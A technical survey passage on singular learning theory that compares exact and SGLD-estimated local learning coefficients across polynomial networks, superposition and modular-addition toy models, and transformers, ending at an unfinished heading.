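The closest experiment is in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*. Watanabe's tanh example inspired it, but the networks use ReLU and SiLU (also called swish). Watanabe's example has a zero target and a growing number of hidden units, while this experiment varies the target, with m = 3, 4 or 5 hidden units. The estimated learning coefficient is the slope of the average loss against 1/β. This relationship was close to linear, and the ReLU and SiLU estimates were close to each other.

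No exact value was available for comparison. The paper gives (3m + 1)/2 as the coefficient the networks would have if they were minimally singular, which is 5, 6.5 or 8 for m = 3, 4 or 5. The line's straightness is weak evidence of accuracy, because a chain that explores too few directions can also produce a straight line with the wrong slope. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) uses the same slope method and explains that it assumes the random and bounded terms in Watanabe's expansion vary little with temperature.

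Wei and Lau used tanh networks to test a way of approximating the posterior. They transform a simple distribution with a neural network and compare two starting distributions, a Gaussian and a generalised gamma that imitates the posterior after a resolution of singularities. The gamma version gave better predictions and a lower variational free energy, which is an upper bound on the true free energy. In models where its growth is known, the lowest achievable variational free energy grows as log n times a coefficient that is at least λ. Its slope against log n could therefore provide an upper estimate of λ, but their comparison does not measure how accurate that estimate would be.

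A direct test on two tanh units would be easy to run. With n = 10⁶ and standard normal inputs, an SGLD chain could start at a₁ = 1, a₂ = 1/2 and b₁ = b₂ = 0, where the LLC is 2/3. The step size can be at most about 4 × 10⁻⁶ if the contribution of the steep direction u is to be no more than about 11% too high. At that step size, the chain needs roughly 6,000 steps to spread along the flat direction. A much shorter chain would give an estimate of about 1/2, which reflects only the steep direction. These figures come from direct calculation.

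Networks with two or three hidden units are better test cases than those with one or four, which have multiplicity 2. That multiplicity adds a finite-data bias that is hard to separate from sampling error. Very wide networks are unsuitable because their loss is too flat. With 100 hidden units, the scaling that gives λ = 5 makes K grow as roughly the fortieth power of the first-layer weights. Even with a million data points, these weights can then reach a size of about one, where the small-weight scaling breaks down, so a perfect sampler might not return 5.

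## Polynomial networks

A polynomial network uses a power, x ↦ x^r, as its activation. With L weight matrices and no biases it computes

f(x) = W_L σ(W_(L−1) σ(⋯ σ(W₁x))),

where σ raises every entry of a vector to the power r. Each output is a polynomial of degree r^(L−1) in the inputs, and the coefficients of that polynomial are themselves polynomials in the weights. Setting r = 1 gives a deep linear network.

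Polynomial networks suit exact algebra because they compute the true function if and only if a finite list of coefficients matches. For tanh networks, the list is infinite, and reducing it to a finite one takes an extra argument. For a polynomial network, K is equivalent, by Aoyagi's rule for regression, to the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients, which is a polynomial in the weights.

With one unit in every layer and a zero target, this polynomial needs no blow-up. K is proportional to

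w_L² · w_(L−1)^(2r) ⋯ w₁^(2r^(L−1)),

so λ = 1/(2r^(L−1)) and m = 1. For squaring units and five layers, λ is 1/32, while the half-codimension is 1/2. Polynomial networks therefore contain the case that linear networks lack, in which K is flatter than quadratic all along a smooth piece of the fibre.

### An algorithm for two parameters

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues compute the exact LLC at the origin for any polynomial K(x, y) with rational coefficients. Their algorithm builds on a method Alexander Varchenko introduced in 1976.

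The method starts from the Newton polygon, which is the Newton polyhedron in two variables. The diagonal enters the polygon at a point (δ, δ), where δ is the Newton distance. If K is normalised, λ = 1/δ.

K is normalised if the diagonal enters at a corner, or along a horizontal or vertical side. Otherwise the diagonal crosses a sloping edge, and the monomials on that edge are all of similar size when y is proportional to x^p, for some p. If neither p nor 1/p is a whole number, K is normalised. If p is a whole number, setting z = y/x^p turns the terms on the edge into a polynomial in z multiplied by a power of x, and K is then normalised if no root of this polynomial has multiplicity greater than δ. If 1/p is a whole number, the same test applies with x and y swapped.

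If a root b has a larger multiplicity, K is flatter along the curve y = bx^p than the polygon indicates. The algorithm then replaces y with y + bx^p, which moves the curve onto the x-axis, and starts again with the new polygon. This substitution has Jacobian 1, so it does not change λ.

Only one root can have such a high multiplicity, because that multiplicity is more than half of the one-variable polynomial's degree. The root must also be rational, because an irrational root would have algebraic conjugates with the same multiplicity. The algorithm can therefore work entirely with fractions.

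As an example, take the polynomial

K = (x + y)² + 2x⁴ + y⁴.

1. The lowest monomials are x², 2xy and y², so the polygon has an edge from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The diagonal crosses it at δ = 1, which would give λ = 1.
2. On this edge, K is x²(1 + z)² with z = y/x. The root z = −1 has multiplicity 2, which is greater than δ, so K is not normalised.
3. Replacing y with y − x gives y² + 2x⁴ + (y − x)⁴. Its polygon has an edge from (4, 0) to (0, 2), and the diagonal crosses it at δ = 4/3.
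4. The terms on this edge are y² + 3x⁴ = x⁴(z² + 3), now with z = y/x². Both roots have multiplicity 1, so K is normalised and λ = 3/4.

### When to stop

Varchenko's procedure can go on forever, as it does for K = ((1 − x)y − x)². This K is the square of a function with nonzero gradient at the origin, so λ = 1/2. K vanishes on the curve y = x/(1 − x) = x + x² + x³ + …, and each substitution removes only one term of this series. The successive values of 1/δ are 1, 3/4, 2/3, 5/8 and so on, which approach 1/2 but never reach it.

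Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues solve this problem by bounding the degree of the substitution terms the algorithm needs. If K has degree d_x in x and d_y in y, it only needs terms of degree below (d_y + ½)d_x. If K is still not normalised after these substitutions, λ is exactly 1/m, where m is the multiplicity of the root that prevents normalisation. In the example, the bound is 5 and the root has multiplicity 2, so the algorithm stops after five substitutions and returns 1/2.

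The bound comes from the curves y = φ(x), real or complex, on which K vanishes. The discriminant of K is a polynomial in x that measures how close these curves come to one another. Its degree is limited, so two different curves can agree only up to a certain power of x. Once the substitutions have separated all the distinct curves, any remaining multiplicity comes from a single repeated curve.

The number of arithmetic operations grows roughly as d_x² d_y⁴. The same approach also gives most of the other local coefficients. If K contains a factor to the power k, the LLC is 1/k at every smooth point of that factor's curve that lies on no other factor's curve. Only finitely many points remain, and the algorithm handles each one after shifting the origin to it, although shifts by irrational amounts still require further work.

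The restriction to two parameters is much more serious, since Varchenko's substitutions do not easily extend to more variables. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues suggest applying the algorithm to larger models, including transformers, by freezing all but two weights.

### Networks that repeat one weight matrix

To get deep networks with only two parameters, they used the same matrix in every layer:

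W = [ θ₁ + θ₂, θ₁² ; θ₁², θ₂² ],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The true function is zero, and the parameter under study is θ₁ = θ₂ = 0. With a single layer, K is equivalent to the polynomial worked out above, with x = θ₁ and y = θ₂. The results for r = 2 were:

| Layers L | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
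| 3 | 3/28 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 1/20 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 3/124 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

For r = 3 the error was 57% to 63% at depths 2 to 4, and for r = 4 it was 38% at depth 2 and 47% at depth 3. Every estimate was too low. The exact calculation took 220 seconds for the deepest network in the table, and most of that time went to expanding the polynomial. The SGLD runs took seven to ten minutes each, though on different hardware.

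All the exact values fit the formula

λ = 3(r − 1)/(4(r^L − 1)).

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues report this as a pattern in their results. It holds for every r ≥ 2 and every L, as a scaling argument shows that does not come from a published source. Each coefficient of the output is a sum of products of D entries of W, where

D = 1 + r + … + r^(L−1) = (r^L − 1)/(r − 1).

Let s = θ₁ + θ₂, and suppose s shrinks as v² while θ₁ shrinks as v. All four entries of W then shrink as v², so the output shrinks as v^(2D) and K as v^(4D). The function (s² + θ₁⁴)^D shrinks at the same rate as K, which suggests that the two are equivalent. An induction over the layers confirms this, because the leading part of the network computes the zero function only when s and θ₁ are both zero. The learning coefficient of s² + θ₁⁴ is 3/4, and raising a function to the power D divides its coefficient by D, so λ = 3/(4D).

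For the three networks that the program could not finish within an hour, this gives 3/484 (r = 3, L = 5), 3/340 (r = 4, L = 4) and 3/1364 (r = 4, L = 5). The multiplicity is 1 in every case.

λ can fall with depth even when a network doesn't repeat its weights, though repetition, which Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues suggest as the cause, adds to the decline. In a network with one squaring unit per layer and a zero target, λ falls from 1/2 at one layer to 1/32 at five if each layer has its own weight, and to 1/62 if all layers share one weight. In both cases, if the target is any other function that the network can compute, λ is 1/2 at every depth.

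### Why the estimates were too low

The large errors are only limited evidence against SGLD, because the experiment used the same settings for every network, with γ = 1, a step size of 10⁻⁵ and five chains of 10,000 steps. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues acknowledge that SGLD estimates are sensitive to such choices. They ran the chains with DevInterp, a library whose creators warn in *Welcome to devinterp's documentation!* (Timaeus, 2024) that LLC estimation is "more of an art than a science". A fair test of the method's potential would tune each chain with the usual diagnostics before looking at the exact answer.

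Short chains may explain part of the error, although this is an inference from the settings rather than a published finding. In 10,000 steps of size 10⁻⁵, the noise alone moves each parameter by about √(10⁻⁵ × 10⁴) ≈ 0.3, whereas the localising prior has width 1. The chain therefore explores a much smaller region than the prior allows.

Whether this matters depends on the width of the region that the chain has to fill. In the flattest direction, where θ₂ = −θ₁, K grows as the power 4D of the distance from the origin. For r = 2, n = 10⁶, β = 1/log n and inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the tempered posterior extends to a distance in θ₁ of about

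- 0.07 at depth 1,
- 0.4 at depth 2,
- 0.6 at depth 3,
- 0.7 at depths 4 and 5.

At depth 1 the chain covers the region easily. From depth 3 on, it spends most of its time in the middle, where the loss is nearly zero, so the average loss is too low. The widths level off with depth much as the errors do.

This can't be the whole explanation. At depth 1, the region would be as wide as the chain's spread only if the dataset were small, around 1,000 examples. With more data, the 9.7% error must have another cause. The argument is also weaker for normally distributed inputs, because at depth 5 the network raises its inputs to the sixteenth power, so a few large inputs dominate the loss and narrow the region. At depths 4 and 5, the region is nearly as wide as the prior, so even perfect samples would give somewhat low estimates. Repeating the experiment with ten times as many steps would let the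 noise spread to the width of the prior and show how much of the error remains.

Multiplicity does not explain the error, since m = 1 throughout. Relative error exaggerates the trend because λ shrinks so fast with depth. For r = 2, the absolute error is largest at depth 2 (0.096) and is only 0.018 at depth 5.

The estimates were better at ranking the networks. The twelve cases with both an exact value and an estimate contain ten different networks, since the activation plays no role at depth 1. The estimates ordered 42 of the 45 pairs correctly (93%), and all pairs correctly for r = 2. But most of the pairs are easy to order because the exact values span a factor of 40.

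SGLD failed completely on the three networks with D = 85, 121 and 341, returning undefined numbers. The largest D among the successful runs was 40. As in deep linear networks, the likely cause of the failures is that the loss rises too abruptly for the step size.

### Nodes and cusps

An LLC describes the loss near one parameter. Graziani's theorem about the rank of the map from weights to functions identifies a kind of structure that no such local measurement can detect.

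The functions that a network can compute form a curved surface, usually with many dimensions, inside the space of all polynomials of the right degree. The surface is smooth at most points, but at a singular point it may cross itself or come to a sharp edge. In every architecture whose singular points mathematicians had fully worked out, a smaller network of the same type could compute the singular functions. Graziani (2026), in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, found singular functions that no smaller network can compute or approximate arbitrarily well. He calls them exceptional singularities.

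Two curves with a single parameter t show how a node and a cusp can differ in their effect on λ. The curve (t² − 1, t³ − t) passes through the origin at t = 1 and t = −1 in different directions, forming a node. If the origin is the truth, K is quadratic near both values of t, so the LLC is 1/2 at each, as it is at every other point of the curve. The curve (t², t³) has a cusp, or sharp point, at t = 0, where its derivative vanishes. If the truth is at the cusp, K is equivalent to t⁴ near t = 0, and the LLC is 1/4.

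Graziani's theorem extends this contrast to functions that smaller networks can neither compute nor approximate arbitrarily well. As before, d is the number of weights minus the number of continuous symmetries, one rescaling per hidden unit. If the rank is d at every real parameter that computes the function, λ has its ordinary value d/2. If the rank drops to r at one of these parameters inside the allowed region, the bound (d + r)/4 applies. Here r denotes the rank, not the activation power.

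For the cusp (t², t³), d = 1 and r = 0, so the bound is 1/4, the exact value.

Near a parameter where the rank is d, we can choose coordinates so that the function depends linearly on d of them and not at all on the rest. K is then equivalent to a sum of d squares, and the LLC is d/2. The global coefficient is the smallest of these local values, so it is also d/2, no matter how many branches of the surface meet at the function.

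The smallest known example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two squaring units and two outputs. The function is

((x² + y²)², (x² − y²)²).

One way to compute it is to pass x and y to the first hidden layer, which squares them. The next matrix forms x² + y² and x² − y², and the second hidden layer squares those. Another way starts with x + y and x − y. From their squares, the second matrix forms x² + y² and 2xy, and the last matrix uses the identity

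(x² − y²)² = (x² + y²)² − (2xy)².

No rescaling or reordering of units turns one network into the other. Graziani shows that only one other solution exists up to symmetry, and it requires complex weights. Each solution lies on its own eight-dimensional branch of the surface. The directions along the two real branches together span at least nine dimensions, so the surface has a node there.

The network has 12 weights and four rescaling symmetries, so d = 8. Its LLC is 4 at both real solutions, the same as for a typical function. Researchers therefore cannot tell from an accurate LLC estimate whether the function has a second implementation, or which of the two the network uses. This is a limitation for interpretability because the two implementations compute different intermediate quantities.

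The example is also a weak test of an estimator, because half the rank of the Hessian gives 4 too. Still, if a sampler gives clearly different values at the two solutions, at least one of those values must be wrong.

The surface can also be singular because of a branch that the network approaches only as its weights grow without bound. For example, two units with output weights 1/t and −1/t can compute ((x + ty)^r − x^r)/t, which tends to r x^(r−1) y as t goes to zero. A bounded parameter region excludes such branches, so they do not affect λ either.

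All the exceptional singularities Graziani has found are nodes. He checked nineteen deep architectures with exact arithmetic, and gives an example with one hidden layer, whose 14 units raise combinations of three inputs to the eighth power. For the nineteen deep architectures, he proves only that λ is at most d/2, because finding the exact value would require knowing every real solution.

Cusps of this type are impossible if the activation power is large enough. Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, prove that if the power exceeds

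9(w(w − 1))^(L−1),

where w is the largest width, the rank drops only at parameters with an inactive or redundant unit. For three weight matrices and width two, the power must be greater than 36. Graziani's theorem then gives λ = d/2 for every function that smaller networks cannot compute or approximate arbitrarily well.

In this regime, a coefficient below d/2 is a sign that a smaller network could compute the same function. Kohn and colleagues also show that an unnecessary unit increases the dimension of the fibre by at least m − 1, where m is the width of the narrower neighbouring layer. Because half the fibre's codimension is an upper bound on λ, an unnecessary unit between two layers of width 10 lowers λ by at least 9/2. Graziani shows that cusps of this type are also impossible in squaring networks with one hidden layer, as many outputs as hidden units, and at least as many inputs as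 hidden units. In deeper squaring networks, a low coefficient might also come from a cusp.

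## Toy networks from interpretability research

Interpretability researchers train small networks on artificial tasks so they can work out exactly what each network has learned. Two of these tasks, compressing several features into two dimensions and adding numbers modulo a prime, have also been used to test estimates of the learning coefficient. The solutions come from ordinary training, whereas most of the deep linear benchmarks used constructed parameters. But only a few of these solutions have a known coefficient.

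### The toy model of superposition

Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced a toy model of it in 2022, and *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* analyses the version with two hidden dimensions. The network is an autoencoder, which tries to reproduce its input:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

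W is a 2 × c matrix that compresses c features into two numbers, and its transpose expands them again. The vector b contains c biases. Each input has a single nonzero entry in a random position, with a value between 0 and 1. The loss is the average squared error, summed over the outputs.

Each feature i has a column W_i, which we can draw as an arrow in the plane. When feature i has the value x, output j is ReLU((W_i·W_j)x + b_j). It should be x if j = i and zero otherwise. Arrows at least 90 degrees apart do not interfere if the biases are zero, because the ReLU removes negative values. Four arrows at right angles therefore reproduce four features perfectly. With more features, some angles must be acute, and negative biases then suppress part of the interference. In the best known arrangement for six features, the arrows have length 1.32 and point to the corners of a regular hexagon, and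 each bias is −0.62. A feature activates its neighbours' outputs only when its value exceeds about 0.71.

Regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero, mainly because of symmetry. The other arrows are arranged symmetrically about each arrow, so the gradient has no sideways component. Every arrow also has the same surroundings, so the gradient can only change the arrows' common length and common bias. Setting the derivatives with respect to these two quantities to zero gives two polynomial equations, which have suitable solutions for five, six, seven and eight arrows.

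A polygon can also have fewer arrows than there are features. The unused features then have arrows of length zero and, usually, negative biases that keep their outputs at zero. An unused feature can instead have a bias of 1/(2c), the feature's average value, so that the network always outputs this average for it. A plus sign marks this variant, as in 5⁺-gon.

### Counting the free directions

With six features, the network has 18 parameters. At the hexagon, rotating all the arrows together leaves the loss unchanged, and the loss rises quadratically in the other 17 directions, so the LLC is 17/2.

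The 5-gon has three more free directions, because small changes to the sixth feature's arrow and bias have no effect. The sixth output stays off, and the negative biases of the other five outputs block any signal from a short sixth arrow. This leaves 14 directions that are not free, so the LLC is 7. In the 5⁺-gon, the sixth arrow must be zero and the sixth bias must be exactly 1/12, so only the rotation is free and the LLC is again 17/2.

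Squares are harder because their biases are zero, which puts some outputs exactly at the kink of the ReLU, where the loss is not analytic. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* lists four possible coefficients for the square, from 4 to 5.5, with either four or five features.

A direct calculation, not from a published source, gives a single value in each case. With four features, widening one right angle narrows another, which causes interference. The excess loss therefore lies between two multiples of the squared distance from the fibre, even though it is not analytic. There are 12 parameters and one direction of rotation, which leaves the loss unchanged, so the volume shrinks as ε^(11/2) and the LLC is 11/2.

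With more than four features, the unused arrows are also constrained. The four active outputs have no negative bias to block interference, so even a very short extra arrow activates at least one of them. Only the rotation and the unused negative biases are free. For six features, this leaves 15 constrained directions and gives an LLC of 15/2. The same count for the 4⁺-gon gives an LLC of 8.

| Arrangement of six features | Loss | Free directions | LLC | Basis |
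|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gon | 0.1111 | 3 | 15/2 | direct calculation |
| 4⁺-gon | 0.1042 | 2 | 8 | direct calculation |
| 5-gon | 0.0687 | 4 | 7 | published |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.0618 | 1 | 17/2 | published |
| 6-gon | 0.0482 | 1 | 17/2 | published |

The published values equal half the rank of the Hessian, so they are weak tests. They can still be used to check whether a sampler stays near the right solution, because several other solutions with different losses are close by.

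### Estimates and transitions between polygons

The researchers trained networks on 1,000 examples, starting with the arrows close to a square. Every 30 epochs, they estimated the LLC using 500 steps of full-batch SGLD with step size 0.001 and γ = 1. The loss stayed level for long periods while the arrows were near one polygon, then dropped suddenly as they rearranged. The estimate rose at each drop.

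The exact coefficients do not always follow this pattern. For the transition from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon, the researchers used an increase of 2, which implies a coefficient of about 5 for the 4⁺-gon. The direct calculation gives 8, so the LLC instead falls by 1.

The estimate may be this low because some chains left the neighbourhood of the square. With 1,000 examples, nβ is 145, and the 5-gon's loss is 0.035 lower than the 4⁺-gon's, so a chain that settled at the 5-gon would return about 7 − 5 = 2. Estimates for some of the most degenerate squares were even negative. Adjusting the step size for each square could correct this, but the researchers kept it fixed during training because they could not predict which polygon would come next.

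They also tested the exact values without SGLD. The 6-gon has a lower loss than the 5-gon but a larger λ, so by the free-energy formula the posterior should put more probability on the 5-gon for small n and on the 6-gon for large n, with the change at n = 601. They sampled the posterior with the No-U-Turn sampler for ten datasets of each size and observed the change between 600 and 700.

This agreement is less precise than it looks. The test seems sensitive to λ, since the predicted change would move to about 430 or 780 if the difference between the two coefficients were 1 or 2 instead of 3/2. But leaving out the formula's constant terms, which depend on the prior and for which the researchers had only a rough approximation, moves the predicted change to about 445. The prediction also omits the factor of one half in front of the squared error in their probability model. Including it would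 move the predicted change to about 1,300.

Larger datasets did not allow a sharper test. At n = 4,000 most chains started near the 5⁺-gon and rarely left it, so the share of samples at each polygon depended mainly on where the chains started.

### Modular addition

In modular addition, the network receives two numbers a and b and must output the remainder of a + b after division by a prime p. Networks that learn the rule typically represent each number as an angle on a circle. They often use several circles with different frequencies, and interpretability researchers call the part of the network that handles each frequency a circuit.

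At a hackathon in Melbourne in October 2023, one team used SGLD to estimate the LLC of such networks. The networks had a hidden layer of GELU units. For those that generalised, the average estimate over five runs rose almost exactly linearly with p.

The team then trained the same architecture on random commutative operations, which have no underlying rule, so the network has to memorise every answer. The estimates for these networks grew roughly quadratically with p. Up to p = 25, they matched the number of memorised answers almost exactly, apart from a constant offset. The fit was worse for larger p, where the networks were hard to train to near-zero loss.

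The linear growth is weak evidence by itself, because the number of parameters also grows linearly with p. The quadratic growth is more informative, because both kinds of network had the same architecture. An estimator that only reflected the parameter count would not have distinguished them or shown that memorising needs a larger coefficient.

The absolute values are less certain. The estimates for generalising networks were about twice the theoretical value, but that value is for an idealised network with one circuit, and every trained network had at least four. For the largest prime, the estimates stayed within about 10% of one another even though the number of circuits varied from four to seven. The team suggested that the chains might be exploring solutions that need only two circuits. Without an exact coefficient for the trained networks, we can't distinguish this explanation from a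 sampler error of a factor of two, which would also leave the line straight.

### A formula for squaring networks

Modular addition is also a standard setting for grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises much later and abruptly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the network moves from a memorising solution with a high LLC to a generalising one with a lower LLC. The paper derives formulas for the LLC of networks with one hidden layer of H squaring units and no biases.

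Each number enters as a list of p zeros and ones with a single one, so a hidden unit has 2p input weights and p output weights. Doubling its input weights and dividing its output weights by four changes nothing, which leaves 3p − 1 directions per unit. If all these directions have independent effects on the function, then

λ = H(3p − 1)/2.

For p = 53 and H = 1,024, the main example in the experiments, this gives 80,896. Half the parameter count is 81,408.

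However, the formula can't be right for this example. It counts the independent ways in which a small change of weights can alter the function, but the task has only 53² possible inputs with 53 outputs each. At most 148,877 changes can therefore be independent, which limits the learning coefficient to half that number, 74,438. The sampler's loss uses only the training set, which contains 40% of the inputs, so the limit for that loss is about 29,800.

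Even in narrower networks, the formula is slightly too high for this task. Each number contributes exactly one active input, so adding a constant to all of a unit's weights for the first number and subtracting it from all its weights for the second has no effect. The coefficient is therefore at most H(3p − 2)/2. Cullen and colleagues describe their formula as a reference value for typical parameters and acknowledge that trained networks may have lower coefficients.

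The calculation for the memorising stage treats the input weights as frozen and counts only the output weights. This puts λ between p(2p − 1)/2 and pH/2, or between 2,783 and 27,136 in the example. Both bounds are below the 80,896 for the generalising stage, which is the opposite of the proposed order. However, the two calculations are not comparable, because only the one for the generalising stage includes the input weights. The formulas therefore don't establish that the generalising solution is simpler, and the evidence for this comes from the estimates.

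### Estimates during grokking

Cullen and colleagues trained the network in the main example with 100 random seeds. The estimated LLC rose and then fell while accuracy on held-out data increased sharply. Training accuracy barely changed during this period, so the LLC estimates captured a change that it missed, even though they used only training data.

The final estimates were proportional to both p and H, as the formula predicts. But estimates for the same trained network differed by orders of magnitude when the researchers changed γ and the step size. They therefore fixed the settings at γ = 5, nβ = 30 and three chains of 700 steps, and compared only relative values.

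Fixed settings do not guarantee that the scaling is correct. If a chain is too short to settle, its estimate is roughly proportional to the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which can also grow with the number of parameters. The researchers measured this sum separately, and it followed the estimated LLC closely until the end of grokking. The sum then rose while the estimate kept falling, so short chains cannot fully explain the estimates.

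It is also unclear how the estimates depend on width. At the hackathon, wider networks had only slightly larger estimates, whereas here the estimates grew in proportion to the width. The two experiments used different activations and sampler settings. Neither had exact values to check the estimates against, so we can't tell whether the networks or the samplers caused the difference.

The same paper contains a better basis for a test, squaring networks with a single output and biases, which compute quadratic polynomials. If the target's second-degree part involves all d inputs in independent ways, and there are at least d hidden units, then λ = (d + 1)(d + 2)/4, which is half the number of coefficients in a quadratic polynomial of d variables.

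With four inputs and 100 hidden units, the network has 601 parameters and λ = 7.5. For normally distributed inputs, every set of weights that computes the target has this LLC. Researchers could therefore train the network and know the exact LLC wherever training ended, if it reached the target. This would test whether an estimator is accurate when a trained solution has hundreds of redundant parameters. It would not test how the estimator handles flatter directions, because the loss is quadratic in every direction that leaves the fibre.

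## Transformers, where no exact value is known

Most alignment uses of the LLC concern language models, which are transformers. Nobody has calculated the exact LLC of a trained transformer, so researchers cannot compare their estimates with a known value, as they can for deep linear networks. They have to rely on weaker checks, and how much these checks matter depends on what the estimates are for.

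### What researchers use the estimates for

LLC estimates can be used to find stages in training that the loss does not reveal. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how a small language model acquires an induction circuit. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and an induction circuit is a group of them that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or part of a word) and predicts whatever followed it. The LLC estimates split the formation of this circuit into two stages. First, heads that look at the previous token started to form, and the estimate fell while the loss barely changed. Then the rest of the circuit formed, the loss fell and the estimate rose.

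In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2025), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues estimated coefficients for single attention heads. For each estimate, they sampled one head's weights and froze the rest of the model. The estimates for different heads diverged during training as the heads took on different roles.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use the method in reverse, choosing training data to favour one solution over another. They trained transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two algorithms fit the training data perfectly: one checks that the brackets nest correctly, and the other only checks that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. For each training string, they estimated each solution's susceptibility, the rate at which the average excess loss near that solution changes as the string is given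 more weight. The strings for which the two susceptibilities differed most were nearly nested or had nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. When Wang and Murfet modified the data accordingly and trained new networks, the share that learned each algorithm changed.

They also estimated susceptibilities for a language model with three million parameters. Giving more weight to the tokens most closely linked to the induction circuit made the circuit form earlier, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it.

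In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2026), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues compared LLC estimates with how far they could compress language models, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits. The two were closely correlated, in some cases linearly.

Levine describes research that tracks such estimates through training as preliminary and mostly limited to small networks, but he notes that related estimators have already found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter language model.

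### Which uses need the true value

| Claim | What the estimates must get right |
|---|---|
| Training passed through a new stage | the direction of change between checkpoints |
| One head is more tightly constrained than another | the order of the two heads |
| The posterior prefers one of two equally good solutions | the order of the two solutions |
| It prefers that solution by a certain factor | the difference between their coefficients |
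| Networks with lower coefficients compress better | the order of the networks |
| A network fits into a certain number of bits | the absolute value |

If two solutions have equal loss and their coefficients differ by Δλ, the free-energy formula gives posterior odds of about n^Δλ, ignoring logarithmic and constant factors. With a million data points, a difference of 1/2 gives odds of about a thousand to one. An estimator that doubled every coefficient would still rank the solutions correctly, but it would give odds of about a million to one.

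Most published claims are about how estimates rank or change, which is why Hitchcock and Hoogland designed their order test. Lau and colleagues likewise interpret their estimates for the image classifier ResNet18 only by comparing runs that differ in one training setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave lower estimates and better test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs.

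Relative claims are only safe if the error is similar in the cases being compared. In the deep linear networks that learned their target one rank at a time, the sampler's error shrank, and this looked like an increase in complexity. The same could happen in a transformer whose loss surface becomes steeper during training, where we have no exact value to check the estimate against.

The patterning experiment depends less on the exact coefficient than its description suggests. Wang and Murfet describe their method as raising the LLC of the unwanted solution, but if a network matches the truth on every training input, reweighting those inputs by positive factors leaves λ unchanged. The excess loss K is then a weighted sum of non-negative terms, one for each input, so the reweighting keeps K between two constant multiples of its old value. Only adding inputs or removing them completely can change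 λ. Milder reweighting changes the constant factor in the volume law, which also affects the posterior odds, and it changes estimates made with finite data. The method therefore needs the sampler to get the response of the loss right near each solution, which an accurate λ would not guarantee.

### Four assumptions that fail

In the exact benchmarks, the tested parameter is an exact optimum, the data are independent, the true distribution is known, and the sampler is expected to converge to the right distribution. For language models, the first three conditions do not hold, and nobody can verify the fourth. The calculations below are not from a published source.

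A trained transformer is not at an exact minimum of its loss. Hitchcock and Hoogland, for example, trained theirs for 75,000 steps with weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero and would keep them away from the minimum however long training lasted. If the sampler settles around a nearby minimum whose loss is lower by g, the estimate is about

λ − nβg.

With nβ = 30, a gap of 0.1 lowers the estimate by 3. With a million data points and β = 1/log n, the same gap lowers it by about 7,200, which helps explain why researchers prefer small values of nβ for transformers.

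Checkpoints in the middle of training can be near saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Levine points out that the LLC is not defined there, because the volume of parameters with loss below a given level doesn't shrink to zero as that level approaches the saddle's loss. The estimator still returns a number. Suppose the loss is h(x² − y²)/2 and the localising prior has strength γ = 2nβh. Perfect sampling then gives an estimate of −1/3, with 1/6 from the rising direction and −1/2 from the falling one. If γ is nβh or less, the average does not exist, and the result depends on when the chain stops. Levine suggests that a different exponent might replace the LLC at saddles, based on the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below.

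Independence fails because the tokens in a text depend on one another. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues call extending Watanabe's results to dependent data an open research direction. Dependence also makes n ambiguous, since a context of 1,024 tokens could count as one data point or as 1,024. At an exact optimum with a settled sampler, the choice would matter little because λ does not depend on n. It would change only the bias from multiplicity, which would fall from 0.29(m − 1) to 0.10(m − 1) if nβ rose from 30 to 30,720. Away from an optimum, the choice matters far more because the error nβg grows in proportion to nβ.

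In a benchmark, the true function is known and the model can compute it, but no transformer reproduces the exact distribution of human text, so K measures the distance from the best that the model can do. In this case, one condition of Watanabe's theorem is that all optimal parameters in the region give the same distribution. If two nearby parameters predict text differently but equally well on average, their average losses on a finite sample will differ by chance, typically by about s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the difference on one example. A chain that starts at one parameter and moves to the other would shift the estimate by about s√n/log n, or about 72 in either direction with a million examples and s = 1.

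Lau and colleagues acknowledge another problem with real data: they train the network and estimate its LLC on the same sample. They saw no harm from this in deep linear networks, but the labels there contained no noise for the network to fit. Text is much less predictable, so that result is weak evidence that reusing the sample is harmless for text.

Finally, the sampler needs time to converge, and the flattest directions take longest. With nβ = 30, a negligible prior and 4,000 steps of size 10⁻⁴, a quadratic direction with curvature 1 contributes its full 1/2 to the estimate, but one with curvature 0.01 contributes only 0.06. A network with thousands of such flat directions would get a much lower estimate than if the sampler had converged, and if training later made those directions steeper, the estimate would rise without any change in λ.

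Even a settled sampler may explore parameters far from optimal. The estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss, so an estimate of 100 at nβ = 30 means the sampled networks' loss is on average 3.3 higher than the trained network's. In a model with a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, guessing at random gives a loss of only 8.5. The volume law describes the limit as the tolerance approaches zero, so it may not hold at a tolerance of 3.3.

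### Judging samplers by consistency

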